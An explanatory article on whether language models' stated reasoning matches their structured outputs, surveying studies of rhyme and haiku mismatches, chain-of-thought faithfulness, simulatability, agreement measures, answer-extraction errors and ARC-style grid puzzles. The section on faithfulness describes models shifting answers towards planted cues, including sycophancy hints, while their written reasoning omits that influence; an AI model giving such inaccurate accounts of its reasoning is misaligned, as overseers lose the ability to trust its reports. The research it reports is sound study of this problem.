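# Do a language model's explanations match its structured outputs, and what does a mismatch show about understanding?

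## What is being compared, and why agreement is taken as a sign of understanding

A large language model is a program that continues text, so it can follow a question with an answer. People use these models both to explain things (what a haiku is, why one drug suits a patient better than another) and to produce output in a fixed form (an actual haiku, a dosage field in a database record). The explanation and the output sometimes don't match, and researchers dispute what this shows. Some take the mismatch as a sign that the model never understood what it explained well, while others suspect that the required form interfered with its output.

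In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, what an ABAB rhyming scheme is. It correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They also gave it a four-line poem missing the last word of its third line and asked it to fill the blank so that the poem would be ABAB. The first line ended in "out", but GPT-4o chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

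In this example, the definition of ABAB is the *stated reasoning*, meaning any prose a model writes to explain or justify an output, such as a rule, a definition, a worked chain of steps or an account it gives afterwards. The word in the blank is the *structured output*, the part of a response that must have a fixed form and can be checked against that form. Other structured outputs include labels, numbers, grids, programs, JSON records (plain text arranged in named fields that other software can read) and tool calls, which a model uses to trigger actions in other programs. Reasoning and output show *agreement* when the output is what the reasoning implies and *mismatch* when it is not, as with "soft". The case is puzzling because GPT-4o's last answer rules out the simple explanation that it took "out" and "soft" for rhymes.

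### Two stretches of generated text

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces explanations and answers by this same process, so an explanation is more generated text, not a direct measurement of what the model computed. Because each token depends on the tokens before it, whichever comes first, the explanation or the answer, can influence the other, but won't necessarily do so.

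Often the explanation comes first, as in a *chain of thought*, where the model writes out intermediate steps and then the answer. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as two draws. Given a prompt $x$, the model draws a chain $c \sim P(\cdot \mid x)$ and then an answer $a \sim P(\cdot \mid x, c)$, so the answer depends partly on the chain. If the answer comes first, the model draws it from $P(\cdot \mid x)$ alone and then draws the explanation $e \sim P(\cdot \mid x, a)$. That explanation cannot have helped to produce the answer, though it might still happen to describe the computation that did. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), an early paper on the subject, calls explaining before predicting "reasoning" and explaining after predicting "rationalization".

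An output format can implicitly set the order in which a model answers and explains. One prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) requires a strict JSON record with an answer field followed by an explanation field. A model that fills in this record from left to right commits to an answer before it writes any justification, unless it has already reasoned elsewhere, as many recent models do in a separate passage before they respond.

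The order of answer and explanation matters much more in some cases than in others. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, kept the instructions the same and swapped only this order. In one test, the model sees a picture and a sentence and must label the sentence as supported, contradicted or neither. On the contradictions, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a small model from 2025, had an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 79.2 with the explanation first and 52.1 with the answer first. It gave the same label in both orders only 58.1% of the time. On the supported sentences, the order hardly mattered (81.3 against 81.7). In one picture-matching task, putting the answer first gave the better result, 82.5% against 55.5%.

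Liang and colleagues read large gaps of this kind as evidence that the explanations are not causally tied to the predictions. That seems right for explanations that come after the answer. For those that come before it, the gap suggests the opposite, because if the explanation had no influence, moving it should not have changed the label. The picture-matching result suggests, however, that this influence was not always good.

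### Correctness, agreement and faithfulness

Checking whether an output is correct requires comparing it with the world or an answer key, but checking whether it agrees with the explanation requires only the explanation. An output can easily pass one check and fail the other. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) used another language model to judge whether the final answer in each response matched the reasoning before it. If the reasoning concludes B and the final answer is C, the response fails, even if C is correct. The paper includes an example of a correct answer that contradicts its reasoning and one of a wrong answer that follows from its reasoning.

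A model's explanation and its output can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. In the usual textbook definition, a haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables.

| Explanation | Output | Example | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model gives the rule as 5-7-5 and writes a poem of 5-7-5 | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | It gives the rule as 5-7-5 and writes a poem of 5-8-5 | No |
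| Wrong | Right | It gives the rule as 5-8-5 and writes a poem of 5-7-5 | No |
| Wrong | Wrong | It gives the rule as 5-8-5 and writes a poem of 5-8-5 | Yes |

The rhyme case belongs in the second row. The last column applies to these examples, but not to every case in the same row. A model that gives the rule as 5-8-5 and then writes 4-6-4 gets both the rule and the output wrong, and the two don't match. A wrong explanation can also lead to a right output. Striking out the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct even though the method is invalid, and here the reasoning and output agree. *FACT-E* (2026), a paper on how far to trust chains of thought, notes that correct answers often come from flawed steps.

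Faithfulness is harder to check. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes the process that actually produced the output, and nobody can see that process by reading the response. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether people find an explanation coherent and easy to follow. A highly plausible explanation can still misdescribe the process. In the standard demonstration, which *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises from earlier work, researchers plant a cue in the prompt, such as a suggestion that the answer is B. The model's answers shift towards the cue, but its stated reasoning does not change to reflect it. If a model answers B because of the cue and gives a tidy argument for B, the argument agrees with the answer, and B may even be correct, but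 the explanation is unfaithful because it omits the cue's influence.

Agreement therefore does not establish faithfulness. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes this point about chains of thought. A chain in which every step fits the next may be real step-by-step reasoning, or it may be a justification that played no part in producing the answer, and the text looks the same in both cases. In the paper's test, the experimenter alters the written reasoning step so that it no longer fits the question, then checks whether the answer follows the altered step or the original question. If the model truly reasons through its steps, its answer will follow the altered one.

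A mismatch does not settle whether the explanation is faithful either. A model might work through a sum by the steps it writes down and then copy the result wrongly into the answer field. Its explanation would then be accurate except for leaving out the copying error.

Two further findings are reasons to treat these properties as distinct. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data, so anyone who calls an explanation "faithful" should say which test they used. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared the unfaithfulness of chains of thought with the correctness of the answers and found no consistently clear association across datasets and models. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model reached it through the reasoning it wrote out.

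### Why an explanation counts for more than one answer

People treat explanations as evidence of understanding even though they can be this unreliable. Teachers, for example, ask students to explain their exam answers. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) makes a quantitative argument for this practice.

They define understanding by performance. An agent, human or machine, understands a subject if its average score over all the questions in that subject reaches a passing grade (say, 0.7) and its ridiculous answers are very rare (say, below one in a thousand). Since nobody can ask all the questions, an examiner has to draw a random sample and accept high confidence instead of certainty. They calculate that about 1,000 questions are often enough to check the average score, but checking that ridiculous answers are rare enough takes closer to 10,000. No school sets an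 exam that long, and paying people to grade a machine's answers to one would be very expensive.

An explanation lets an examiner ask fewer questions. If the examiner asks for 27 × 43 and the student writes out the procedure for long multiplication, the examiner can also give credit for 27 × 44 and every other product, because the same procedure covers them. Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate the reduction for a test that is half multiplication and half literature. Once the examiner has the multiplication procedure, only literature questions need to be sampled, and each one narrows the uncertainty about the average score as much as four questions from the mixed test. This is because literature makes up only half of the final score, which halves the uncertainty, and halving it by sampling alone takes four times as many questions. In general, if the procedures cover a share $p$ of the questions,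 an examiner without them would need between $1/(1-p)$ and $1/(1-p)^2$ times as many questions.

The saving depends on two assumptions, both of which Leyton-Brown and Shoham state openly. The first is faithfulness, meaning that the agent really used the procedure it offers. The second, which they call the more optimistic, is that the agent would apply the procedure reliably to every question it covers, which amounts to assuming agreement in all the cases that nobody checked.

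This is why a mismatch counts against an agent more than an ordinary wrong answer does. On the same test, an agent that gets half of the literature questions right and always follows a sound multiplication procedure averages 0.75 and passes at 0.7. If it follows the procedure only four times out of five and otherwise gets the product wrong, it averages 0.65 and fails. An examiner who had read the procedure and assumed the agent always followed it would have passed the agent. A single mismatch does not show that the agent departs from its procedure as often as one time in five, but it does show that the examiner's assumption needs checking.

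Leyton-Brown and Shoham give credit for an explanation only if it is an unambiguous procedure, such as a piece of code, an equation or a lookup table. As a warning, they reproduce a ChatGPT session from November 2023. The user described an event B that happens during an event A, and an event C that starts after A starts and ends before B ends, and asked whether B or C started first. The facts do not settle it. ChatGPT gave step-by-step reasons for putting B first, then, after a reminder that events have duration, gave new reasons for putting C first. Neither set of reasons contained anything that could be applied to the next puzzle.

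A definition can serve partly as a procedure. The rule for a haiku, for example, tells you what to count, but people can recite it without being able to use it. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, an online commentary on the rhyme study, similarly argues that students memorise definitions and standard problems and pass exams without any deep understanding. This is a reasonable objection, but it applies less to a student who works through an unfamiliar kind of problem and explains each step, because little of that can be memorised.

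### Integrated and superficial understanding

Whether an explanation deserves the extra credit depends on whether the model has *integrated understanding*, meaning one body of knowledge that guides explaining, recognising and producing. If it does, an error in one of these tasks should also appear in the others. Mancoridis and colleagues imagine a person who believes that haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern. All the haikus this person writes will be wrong in the same way, and presumably the person will also state the wrong rule and reject correct haikus. Correcting the belief should improve all three at once.

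*Superficial understanding* consists of separate learned patterns for explaining and for doing, which can succeed or fail independently. If a model's understanding is superficial, a correct definition should be little help in predicting whether its next poem will be correct, so $P(\text{output right} \mid \text{explanation right})$ should be close to $P(\text{output right} \mid \text{explanation wrong})$. On the integrated view, the first probability should be much higher. However, the two abilities could also be correlated without shared knowledge. Familiar concepts appear often in training text, both as definitions and as examples, so a model with entirely separate patterns might do well at both for the sonnet and badly at both for some obscure figure of speech. Finding the same peculiar error, such as the eighth syllable, in both the rule and the poem is stronger evidence of shared knowledge.

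By this standard, GPT-4o's understanding looks superficial in the rhyme case, since it defined the scheme, failed to use it and then judged the failed pair correctly. But rhyme is an awkward test for a program that learned from written text. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) reports the opposite gap, in which language models that can write rhymed poetry did badly at marking the rhymes in existing poems. In every language tested, they scored below rhymeTagger, a program built for the job. They missed rhymes with different spellings, such as "praise" and "days", and grouped words like "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone" as rhymes, though these end in the same letter but don't rhyme. The paper attributes this to a lack of phonetic sensibility. A model with that weakness could understand what ABAB means and still misjudge which words fit.

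So "soft" has more than one possible explanation, and so does any other mismatch. Four readings compete, and only experiments that vary one factor at a time can tell them apart:

- Separate knowledge: the model learned to define the scheme and to complete poems as two unconnected skills, and only the defining went well.
- A slip in execution: the same knowledge stood behind both answers, but something went wrong between the rule and the word, as when a person who knows how to carry a one forgets to do it.
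- A cost of the format: the model could have done the task with room to try out a few candidate words, and the demand for a single word in a blank took that room away.
- A measurement error: the output was acceptable, and the person or program that graded it misread it or held it to the wrong standard.

The last reading describes a problem that Liang and colleagues ran into in practice. When Qwen-2.5-VL-7B explained before it answered, it often wrapped its JSON in code-block markers, or wrote out a whole caption when the task called for only the caption's label. Simple programs for extracting the answer failed on these responses. The output was cleaner when the model answered first, and training on correctly formatted examples removed most of the errors.

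## How agreement between explanation and output is measured

To check agreement, a researcher works out what the explanation implies for a particular item and compares that with the model's output. This is quick for a rule like "the first and third lines rhyme", but it takes judgement when the rule is loosely worded or the explanation is a long chain of steps. The methods differ mainly in whether a program, a person or a model makes that judgement. Some methods instead check only whether the explanation is correct, which can give a different result.

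### Carrying out the stated rule

The most direct method applies the model's rule to a new input and compares the result with the model's own answer. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 infer rules from a few examples. In one set of tasks, a hidden function turns one list of numbers into another, for instance by keeping only the first item. GPT-4 proposed a rule in English, a language model translated it into a Python program, and a computer ran the program on each new input. When GPT-4 applied its own rules instead, it consistently did worse than the software. In a task about translating made-up commands into sequences of actions, the share of problems solved completely fell from more than 80% with the software to almost zero with GPT-4.

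The totals also set a minimum for the number of disagreements. When GPT-4 answered the list problems directly, without stating a rule, it got 65.1% of the new items right, while programs built from a single proposed rule got 51.6% right. So on at least 13.5% of items, the direct answer was right and the rule's answer was wrong. The true share of disagreements could be much higher, because the totals don't show which items each method got right.

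Most errors in this method come from translating the rule into a program. A program that misstates the rule can make a matching explanation look mismatched, and a translator that fixes a vague rule can hide a real mismatch. Qiu and colleagues read the programs and found that they often represented the English rules faithfully, but this check was informal and did not produce an error rate. People can carry out rules that no program can, such as "use an apt metaphor", but they also fill gaps with common sense that may not have been part of the model's rule.

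### Asking the same model again

It takes less work to have the model judge its own output. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, such as slant rhyme. In a new conversation, they showed the model what it had written and asked whether it was an example of the concept. Their incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the model contradicted itself, so a model that guessed, and was therefore wrong half the time, would score 1. GPT-4o's score of 0.64 means it contradicted itself in 32% of cases.

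A model with a consistent misconception passes this test. If it treats 5-8-5 as the correct haiku pattern, it will write a 5-8-5 haiku and then approve it. A model that approves everything would also do well when asked for true examples. Mancoridis and colleagues guarded against this in a longer version of the test by also having each model write and grade slightly incorrect answers. In that version, the model starts from a benchmark question it answered correctly, writes five related questions, answers them, and grades each answer in a fresh query.

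Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this procedure gives a lower bound on misunderstanding. If the model marks as wrong an answer it produced as correct, either the answer or the verdict is wrong, and the errors it does not detect go uncounted. This establishes a lower bound on errors, but calling every such error a misunderstanding assumes that none were slips, such as a miscounted syllable in an otherwise sound check. The test also compares two outputs, so it is only indirect evidence about the model's explanations unless the second query includes the definition the model gave.

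### Having people rate the explanation

Human raters judge the explanation against a standard and give it a verdict or a score. Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models each define 32 concepts, graded the 224 definitions themselves, and then looked at how the models used the concepts they had defined correctly. Other researchers have had people rate the rules that models state for grid puzzles.

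The result depends on how strict the raters are. Mancoridis and colleagues accepted a definition of a Shakespearean sonnet only if it gave the full rhyme scheme and required iambic pentameter throughout. If a more lenient rater accepted definitions that left out the metre, a model that gave such a definition and then wrote an unmetrical poem would move from "wrong about sonnets" to "explains sonnets but can't write one", even though its answers were the same. Raters who see the output before judging the explanation may also let one judgement influence the other, so it is safer to have different people judge each.

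A bigger limitation is that this method measures whether the model's explanation is correct rather than whether it matches the output. If a rater marks the 5-8-5 rule as wrong, that rating doesn't show whether the model's poem follows the rule.

### Having a second model rate the explanation

Language models can rate thousands of explanations at little cost, and some developers use their consistency ratings as a reward in training. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025), a model judge scored the stance expressed in the reasoning from 1 to 7 and, separately, the stance of the final sentence. This design suits the question of agreement well because a large gap between the two scores would indicate a mismatch, and the scoring does not require deciding which stance is correct. Both scores correlated strongly with human judgements.

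The same study had a judge rate the quality of reasoning in 120 responses and compared its ratings with those of experts. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Kappa was 0.87 for factual correctness and 0.83 for logical consistency, but 0.62 for how well organised the reasoning was. The researchers chose this judge from three candidates because it agreed best with people, so a judge chosen without such a check might agree with them less.

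Model judges can struggle with long chains of reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that checking a chain usually takes more ability than checking an answer, because the judge has to verify every step. A judge that checks only for agreement can avoid some of this work by comparing just the last line of the reasoning with the answer. But if the steps support B and the last line concludes C, the judge will count an answer of C as a match.

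The choice of judge can also change the result considerably. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) collected 10,276 responses in which a planted hint had changed a model's answer, and used three classifiers to check whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The first searched for 38 fixed word patterns and found acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. The second added a panel of three language models to judge the cases the search had missed, and found it in 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, found it in 69.7%. The study tested faithfulness, but measuring agreement between explanation and output involves the same problem.

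Most of the disagreement arose because the second classifier was largely counting mentions of the hint, while Sonnet was asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. For sycophancy hints, such as a professor's suggested answer, the second classifier found acknowledgement in 883 cases where Sonnet found none, and Sonnet found it in only two cases where the second classifier did not. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models under the second classifier and seventh under Sonnet. A judge of agreement between explanation and output needs an instruction as precise as Sonnet's, because "the reasoning supports the answer" could mean that the reasoning names the same option or that its steps lead to that option.

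### Predicting the output from the explanation

If an explanation really states how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do next. Researchers call this property *simulatability*. A predictor, either a person or another model, guesses the model's output with and without the explanation, and the difference in accuracy is the gain:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

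Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain in predictors' accuracy from seeing explanations by the largest gain possible, $1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$. If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 percentage points and the normalised gain is $0.09/0.30 = 0.3$, which means the explanations removed 30% of the errors.

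A predictor usually can't be tested on the item being explained, because the explanation can give away the output, as in "This patient has heart disease because of the chest pain." Sun reduces this problem by using only explanations that point to parts of the input. Mayne and colleagues instead test the predictor on a similar item. The model diagnoses one patient and explains why, and the predictor then guesses the model's diagnosis of another patient who differs in one or two features. The predictor sees the first diagnosis both with and without the explanation, so the two conditions differ only in the explanation.

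Across 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the gain was between 3.8 and 10.8 points, or 11% to 36.5% after normalising. Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong guess. For example, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which doing nothing killed four men and swerving killed four women. It chose to do nothing, citing a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Either choice could look reasonable on its own, and the mismatch with the stated principle showed only in the second dilemma.

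If the second item is too different from the first, the explanation can't provide enough information to predict the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues cite a case in which a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the predictor would also need the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

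The gain also depends on the predictor. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had two model judges predict a model's answers to yes/no questions. Explanations written after the answer raised the weaker judge's accuracy by 0.315 on average and the stronger judge's by 0.156, since the stronger judge was already better without them. People also predicted better with explanations. Hong and Roth warn that predictors tend to anchor on the model's first answer, repeating it whatever the follow-up question is.

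In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (September 2026) reported that model predictors can bypass the explanation altogether, which is a more serious problem. They had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, programs that sort texts into classes such as "dentist" and "surgeon". The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct class would score 50%. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, predictors scored above 70% on several datasets. Even if a predictor matched every correct output, it would need to match 40% of the classifier's errors to reach 70%, because $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. The predictors could therefore anticipate many errors without any information about the classifier, presumably because the same texts were hard for both to classify.

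Adding explanations changed few predictions. For one group of professions, two methods scored the same on average (0.712), although one described dentists with words like "dentistry" and "teeth" and the other described them mainly with a list of academic terms that counted against the class. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

One remedy is to rename the classes "Class_1", "Class_2" and so on, so that predictors can't solve the task from the names. But Poché and colleagues found that explanations can then score well by revealing which class is which. A dummy explanation that gave only the real name of the class beat every genuine method, even though it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

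These results come from predictors with at most 15 billion parameters and no separate reasoning, and the explanations accompanied worked examples, not the test items. Explanations produced small gains for three of the four predictors, so Poché and colleagues do not claim that the predictors made no use of them at all. Their findings are a good reason to distrust raw prediction accuracy. Mayne and colleagues subtract the accuracy without explanations, which removes what the predictor could get right anyway. This subtraction doesn't correct the opposite error, in which a predictor fails to use a good explanation and the gain comes out too small.

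As another control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements helped less, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations are useful as more than general hints about the task, because otherwise the stronger model's explanations should have helped at least as much.

### A worked example

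Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each, and explains its rule for each one. Its explanation is right on 90 questions and its output is right on 70.

| Explanation | Output | Items | Agree in correctness | Output follows from explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 | 5 |
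| **Total** | | **100** | **72** | **74** |

The simplest measure counts the items on which both are right or both are wrong, which gives $66 + 6 = 72$. This sounds high, but two unrelated abilities would also agree often, simply because both are usually right. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the extreme case of two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time and therefore agree on 90.5% of items. In the example, the agreement expected by chance is

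$$p_{\text{exp}} = 0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$$

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the model covers:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}} = \frac{0.72 - 0.66}{1 - 0.66} \approx 0.18$$

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied kappa to right and wrong outcomes to test whether people and image-recognition programs fail on the same pictures. The same measure can be used here if the explanations and the outputs are treated as the two observers.

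With these totals, kappa could not have reached 1, so a value of 0.18 is not as low as it looks. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) shows that observed agreement can't exceed 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies. Here that limit is 0.80, so the highest possible kappa is $(0.80 - 0.66)/0.34 \approx 0.41$. The limit becomes severe when explanations are nearly always right. If 94% of explanations and 60% of outputs are correct, kappa can't exceed about 0.17. If every explanation is correct, kappa is 0 however good the outputs are, as Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove for two observers in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Their simulations also show that kappa is noisy, with a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide even at 400 items. With 100 items, the interval would be roughly twice as wide.

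A different measure ignores the wrong explanations and asks how often the output fails when the explanation is right. This is $24/90$, or 27%. Since the questions are two-way, some of the 66 successes could be lucky guesses, and this is why Mancoridis and colleagues double the figure for such questions. Suppose a model knows the answer to some questions and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. It then fails on a share $1 - c$ of its guesses, so its failure rate $f$ implies that it guessed on a share

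$$\frac{f}{1 - c} = \frac{0.267}{0.5} \approx 0.53$$

of the questions. The same 24 failures can therefore appear as 27% or 53%, and critics dispute the doubled form. It is a reasonable estimate of how often the model guessed if it only ever knows or guesses. A model that confidently applies a bad shortcut to some items is doing neither.

All of these figures measure correctness. To measure agreement, someone also has to apply the ten wrong rules. Suppose five of the six wrong outputs are what the wrong rule gives, and three of the four right outputs come from a wrong rule that happens to work on that item, as when striking out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4. The outputs then follow from the explanation on $66 + 3 + 5 = 74$ items.

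The two totals are close only because the cases they count differently nearly cancel out. Agreement in correctness includes one double failure whose output is unrelated to the stated rule, and it omits three outputs that do follow from their stated rules. If none of the ten outputs given with wrong rules had followed from those rules, the last column would have dropped to 66, but the 72%, the kappa of 0.18 and the 27% would have stayed the same.

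The last column matters for the question about understanding because it shows how often a wrong rule is paired with the wrong output it implies. That pairing is one sign of integrated understanding, and measures of correctness can't detect it. In the example, outputs follow the wrong rules in 8 of 10 cases (80%) and the right rules in 66 of 90 (73%), so the two rates are similar. Ten items are too few to establish this, and random answers to a two-way question would follow any rule half the time. The same result with more items would be much better evidence that explanations and outputs draw on the same knowledge than a high score for correctness.

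### False mismatches from reading the output

Every method except simulatability tested with a careful human reader relies on a program or a judge to find the answer in what the model wrote. When the program or judge misreads the output, a correct answer is usually marked wrong. If the explanation was right, the item is then counted in the second row of the table, where it looks like a failure to apply known rules. If 10 of the 24 items in that row were reading errors, the true failure rate would be $14/90$, or 16%, instead of 27%.

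The simplest cause of a mismatch is a response that stops too early. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, on 1,319 school maths problems and changed only the maximum length of its responses. Accuracy rose from 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens to 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. At 256 tokens it was 51.55%, and 59.2% of responses were cut off. When the model first reasoned in a separate passage, the 256-token limit left no room for an answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. A reader who looked only at the reasoning might find it sound and conclude that the model couldn't act on it.

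The program that extracts the answer can matter almost as much. Verma scored the same responses with three such programs. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%, taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87%, and looking for phrases like "answer is" or a closing equals sign gave 54.59%. The third program often picked up a number from the middle of the working. Programs that compare text literally also reject equivalent answers, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) passes such cases to a language model, whose verdicts on a sample of 100 responses matched human ones more than 95% of the time. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a separate model to extract the final choice without trying to solve the question. That model has two extra codes, one for no clear answer and one for several conflicting answers, so that unreadable responses are recorded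 separately from wrong ones.

Many multiple-choice evaluations don't have the model write an answer. They compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of its response and count the most probable letter as its choice. This is quick and avoids having to extract an answer from text. But if the model would have begun its response with "Sure", the letters' probabilities at that position are weak evidence of the answer it would have given.

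Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this first-token choice with the answer in the written text for six models. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the two differed on 51.4% of items for Llama2-7b-Chat and on 9.0% for Mixtral-8x7b. On survey questions about public issues, they differed up to 66.2% of the time, partly because models refused to answer in the text. Telling a model to start with a single letter usually improved agreement, but showing it a sample answer often reduced it. When the sample read "Answer: C", Llama2-70b-Chat's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time.

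As in the worked example, similar accuracy scores can hide most of the disagreement on individual questions. Llama2-7b-Chat scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens, a gap of 6.1 points, although the two methods gave different answers on more than half of the questions.

A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more stable than first-token answers when the question was changed, except where the two already agreed. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of first-token error. The model may begin with a word that is not an option, or with a letter that means something else, as in "A possible answer could be C", which is scored as A.

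The problem persists in newer models, though its size varies. Verma found that Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% on a sample of MMLU when it wrote out its answers, but 21.1% when only its first token was scored, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Anyone who compares a written explanation with a first-token choice therefore needs to check that the model would choose the same letter when it writes out its answer.

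## Stated rules and produced grids in visual puzzles

Puzzles that ask for a grid of coloured squares allow a stricter comparison of a model's stated rules and its outputs than multiple-choice questions do. A one-letter answer can match an explanation by luck, but a grid can have hundreds of cells, so one that follows the stated rule throughout rarely does so by coincidence. These puzzles also show that a rule and a grid can agree perfectly while both miss the concept behind the puzzle.

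### How the puzzles work

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first of these puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the rule behind all the pairs and apply it to a new grid. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, worried that ARC might be too hard to be useful for research and built an easier set around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count". Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, for a total of 480 test grids.

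In one task, every grid contains several shapes at different heights, and the transformation deletes the top and bottom ones. People see the grids as coloured pictures, but models usually receive them as rows of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour. The digits are arbitrary labels, so a rule about "the highest number" is unrelated to the puzzle, even if it happens to fit the examples.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave all 480 items to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models had to return a JSON record with two fields, a rule in words and then the finished grid. A grid counted as correct only if every cell was right and the model had used the requested format.

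The rules needed human judgement, so one member of the team rated each rule, a second reviewed the rating, and the team discussed any disagreement until it reached a consensus. A rule was *intended* if it captured the concept the designers had in mind, *unintended* if it fitted the example pairs in some other way, and *incorrect* if it did not fit them. When four raters worked independently on 192 of the rules, any two raters agreed 84.8% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.70.

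In the task with the top and bottom shapes, Claude gave the intended rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour number, and deleting the first two. The team rated this rule unintended rather than incorrect because it fits the examples, although it produced the wrong grid for the test. o3 proposed deleting all the smallest shapes, which is incorrect because it does not fit every example.

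### Right grids from unintended rules

When the grids were written as digits, o3 at medium reasoning effort got 77.1% of the items right, or 75.6% when it could also write and run Python code. People got 73% right. On these scores alone, o3 seems at least as good as people at the kind of abstraction ConceptARC tests.

About 27% of o3's correct grids in the condition with Python came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids. The table shows how rules and grids combined for each model at medium effort with Python. The two middle columns are derived from the published ratings. Figures are percentages of the 480 items, except in the last column, which leaves out responses with unclear rules or unreadable grids.

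| Model and input | Right grid | Right grid, but unintended or incorrect rule | Wrong grid, but intended rule | Rule describes the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 20.6 | 2.3 | 98.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 10.2 | 13.3 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 16.7 | 2.3 | 94.5 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.6 | 97.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 2.7 | 10.4 | 96.6 |
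| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 93.6 |

An unintended rule can be far from the concept a task is about, as with one of o3's rules for a task about extracting objects. The grid contains a repeating pattern, and the solver has to return a single copy of it. o3 took the most common colour as the background, deleted the background cells from each row and closed the gaps. It then looked for the shortest stretch that repeats within each row, and then for the shortest block of rows that repeats from top to bottom.

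Suppose a row reads 0 3 5 0 3 5 0, with 0 as the background. Deleting the zeros leaves 3 5 3 5, and the shortest repeating stretch is 3 5, which is one copy of the object. But if the object has a gap, as in 3 0 5 0 0 3 0 5, the rule again gives 3 5 and loses the gap. Someone who saw the pattern as copies of an object would keep the gap. The rule works on the examples in the task because none of their objects has a gap.

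Beger and colleagues point out that unintended rules are not mistakes. A handful of examples always fits more than one rule, and the designers' rule is only the one that people tend to find natural. Claude solved one task about overlapping shapes by looking for the colour with the lowest density, meaning the fewest cells for the size of the box around it, instead of the shape at the bottom of the stack. This rule would also have worked on the task's other test grids, but it generalises badly because it would fail on a similar puzzle in which the bottom shape happened to be dense.

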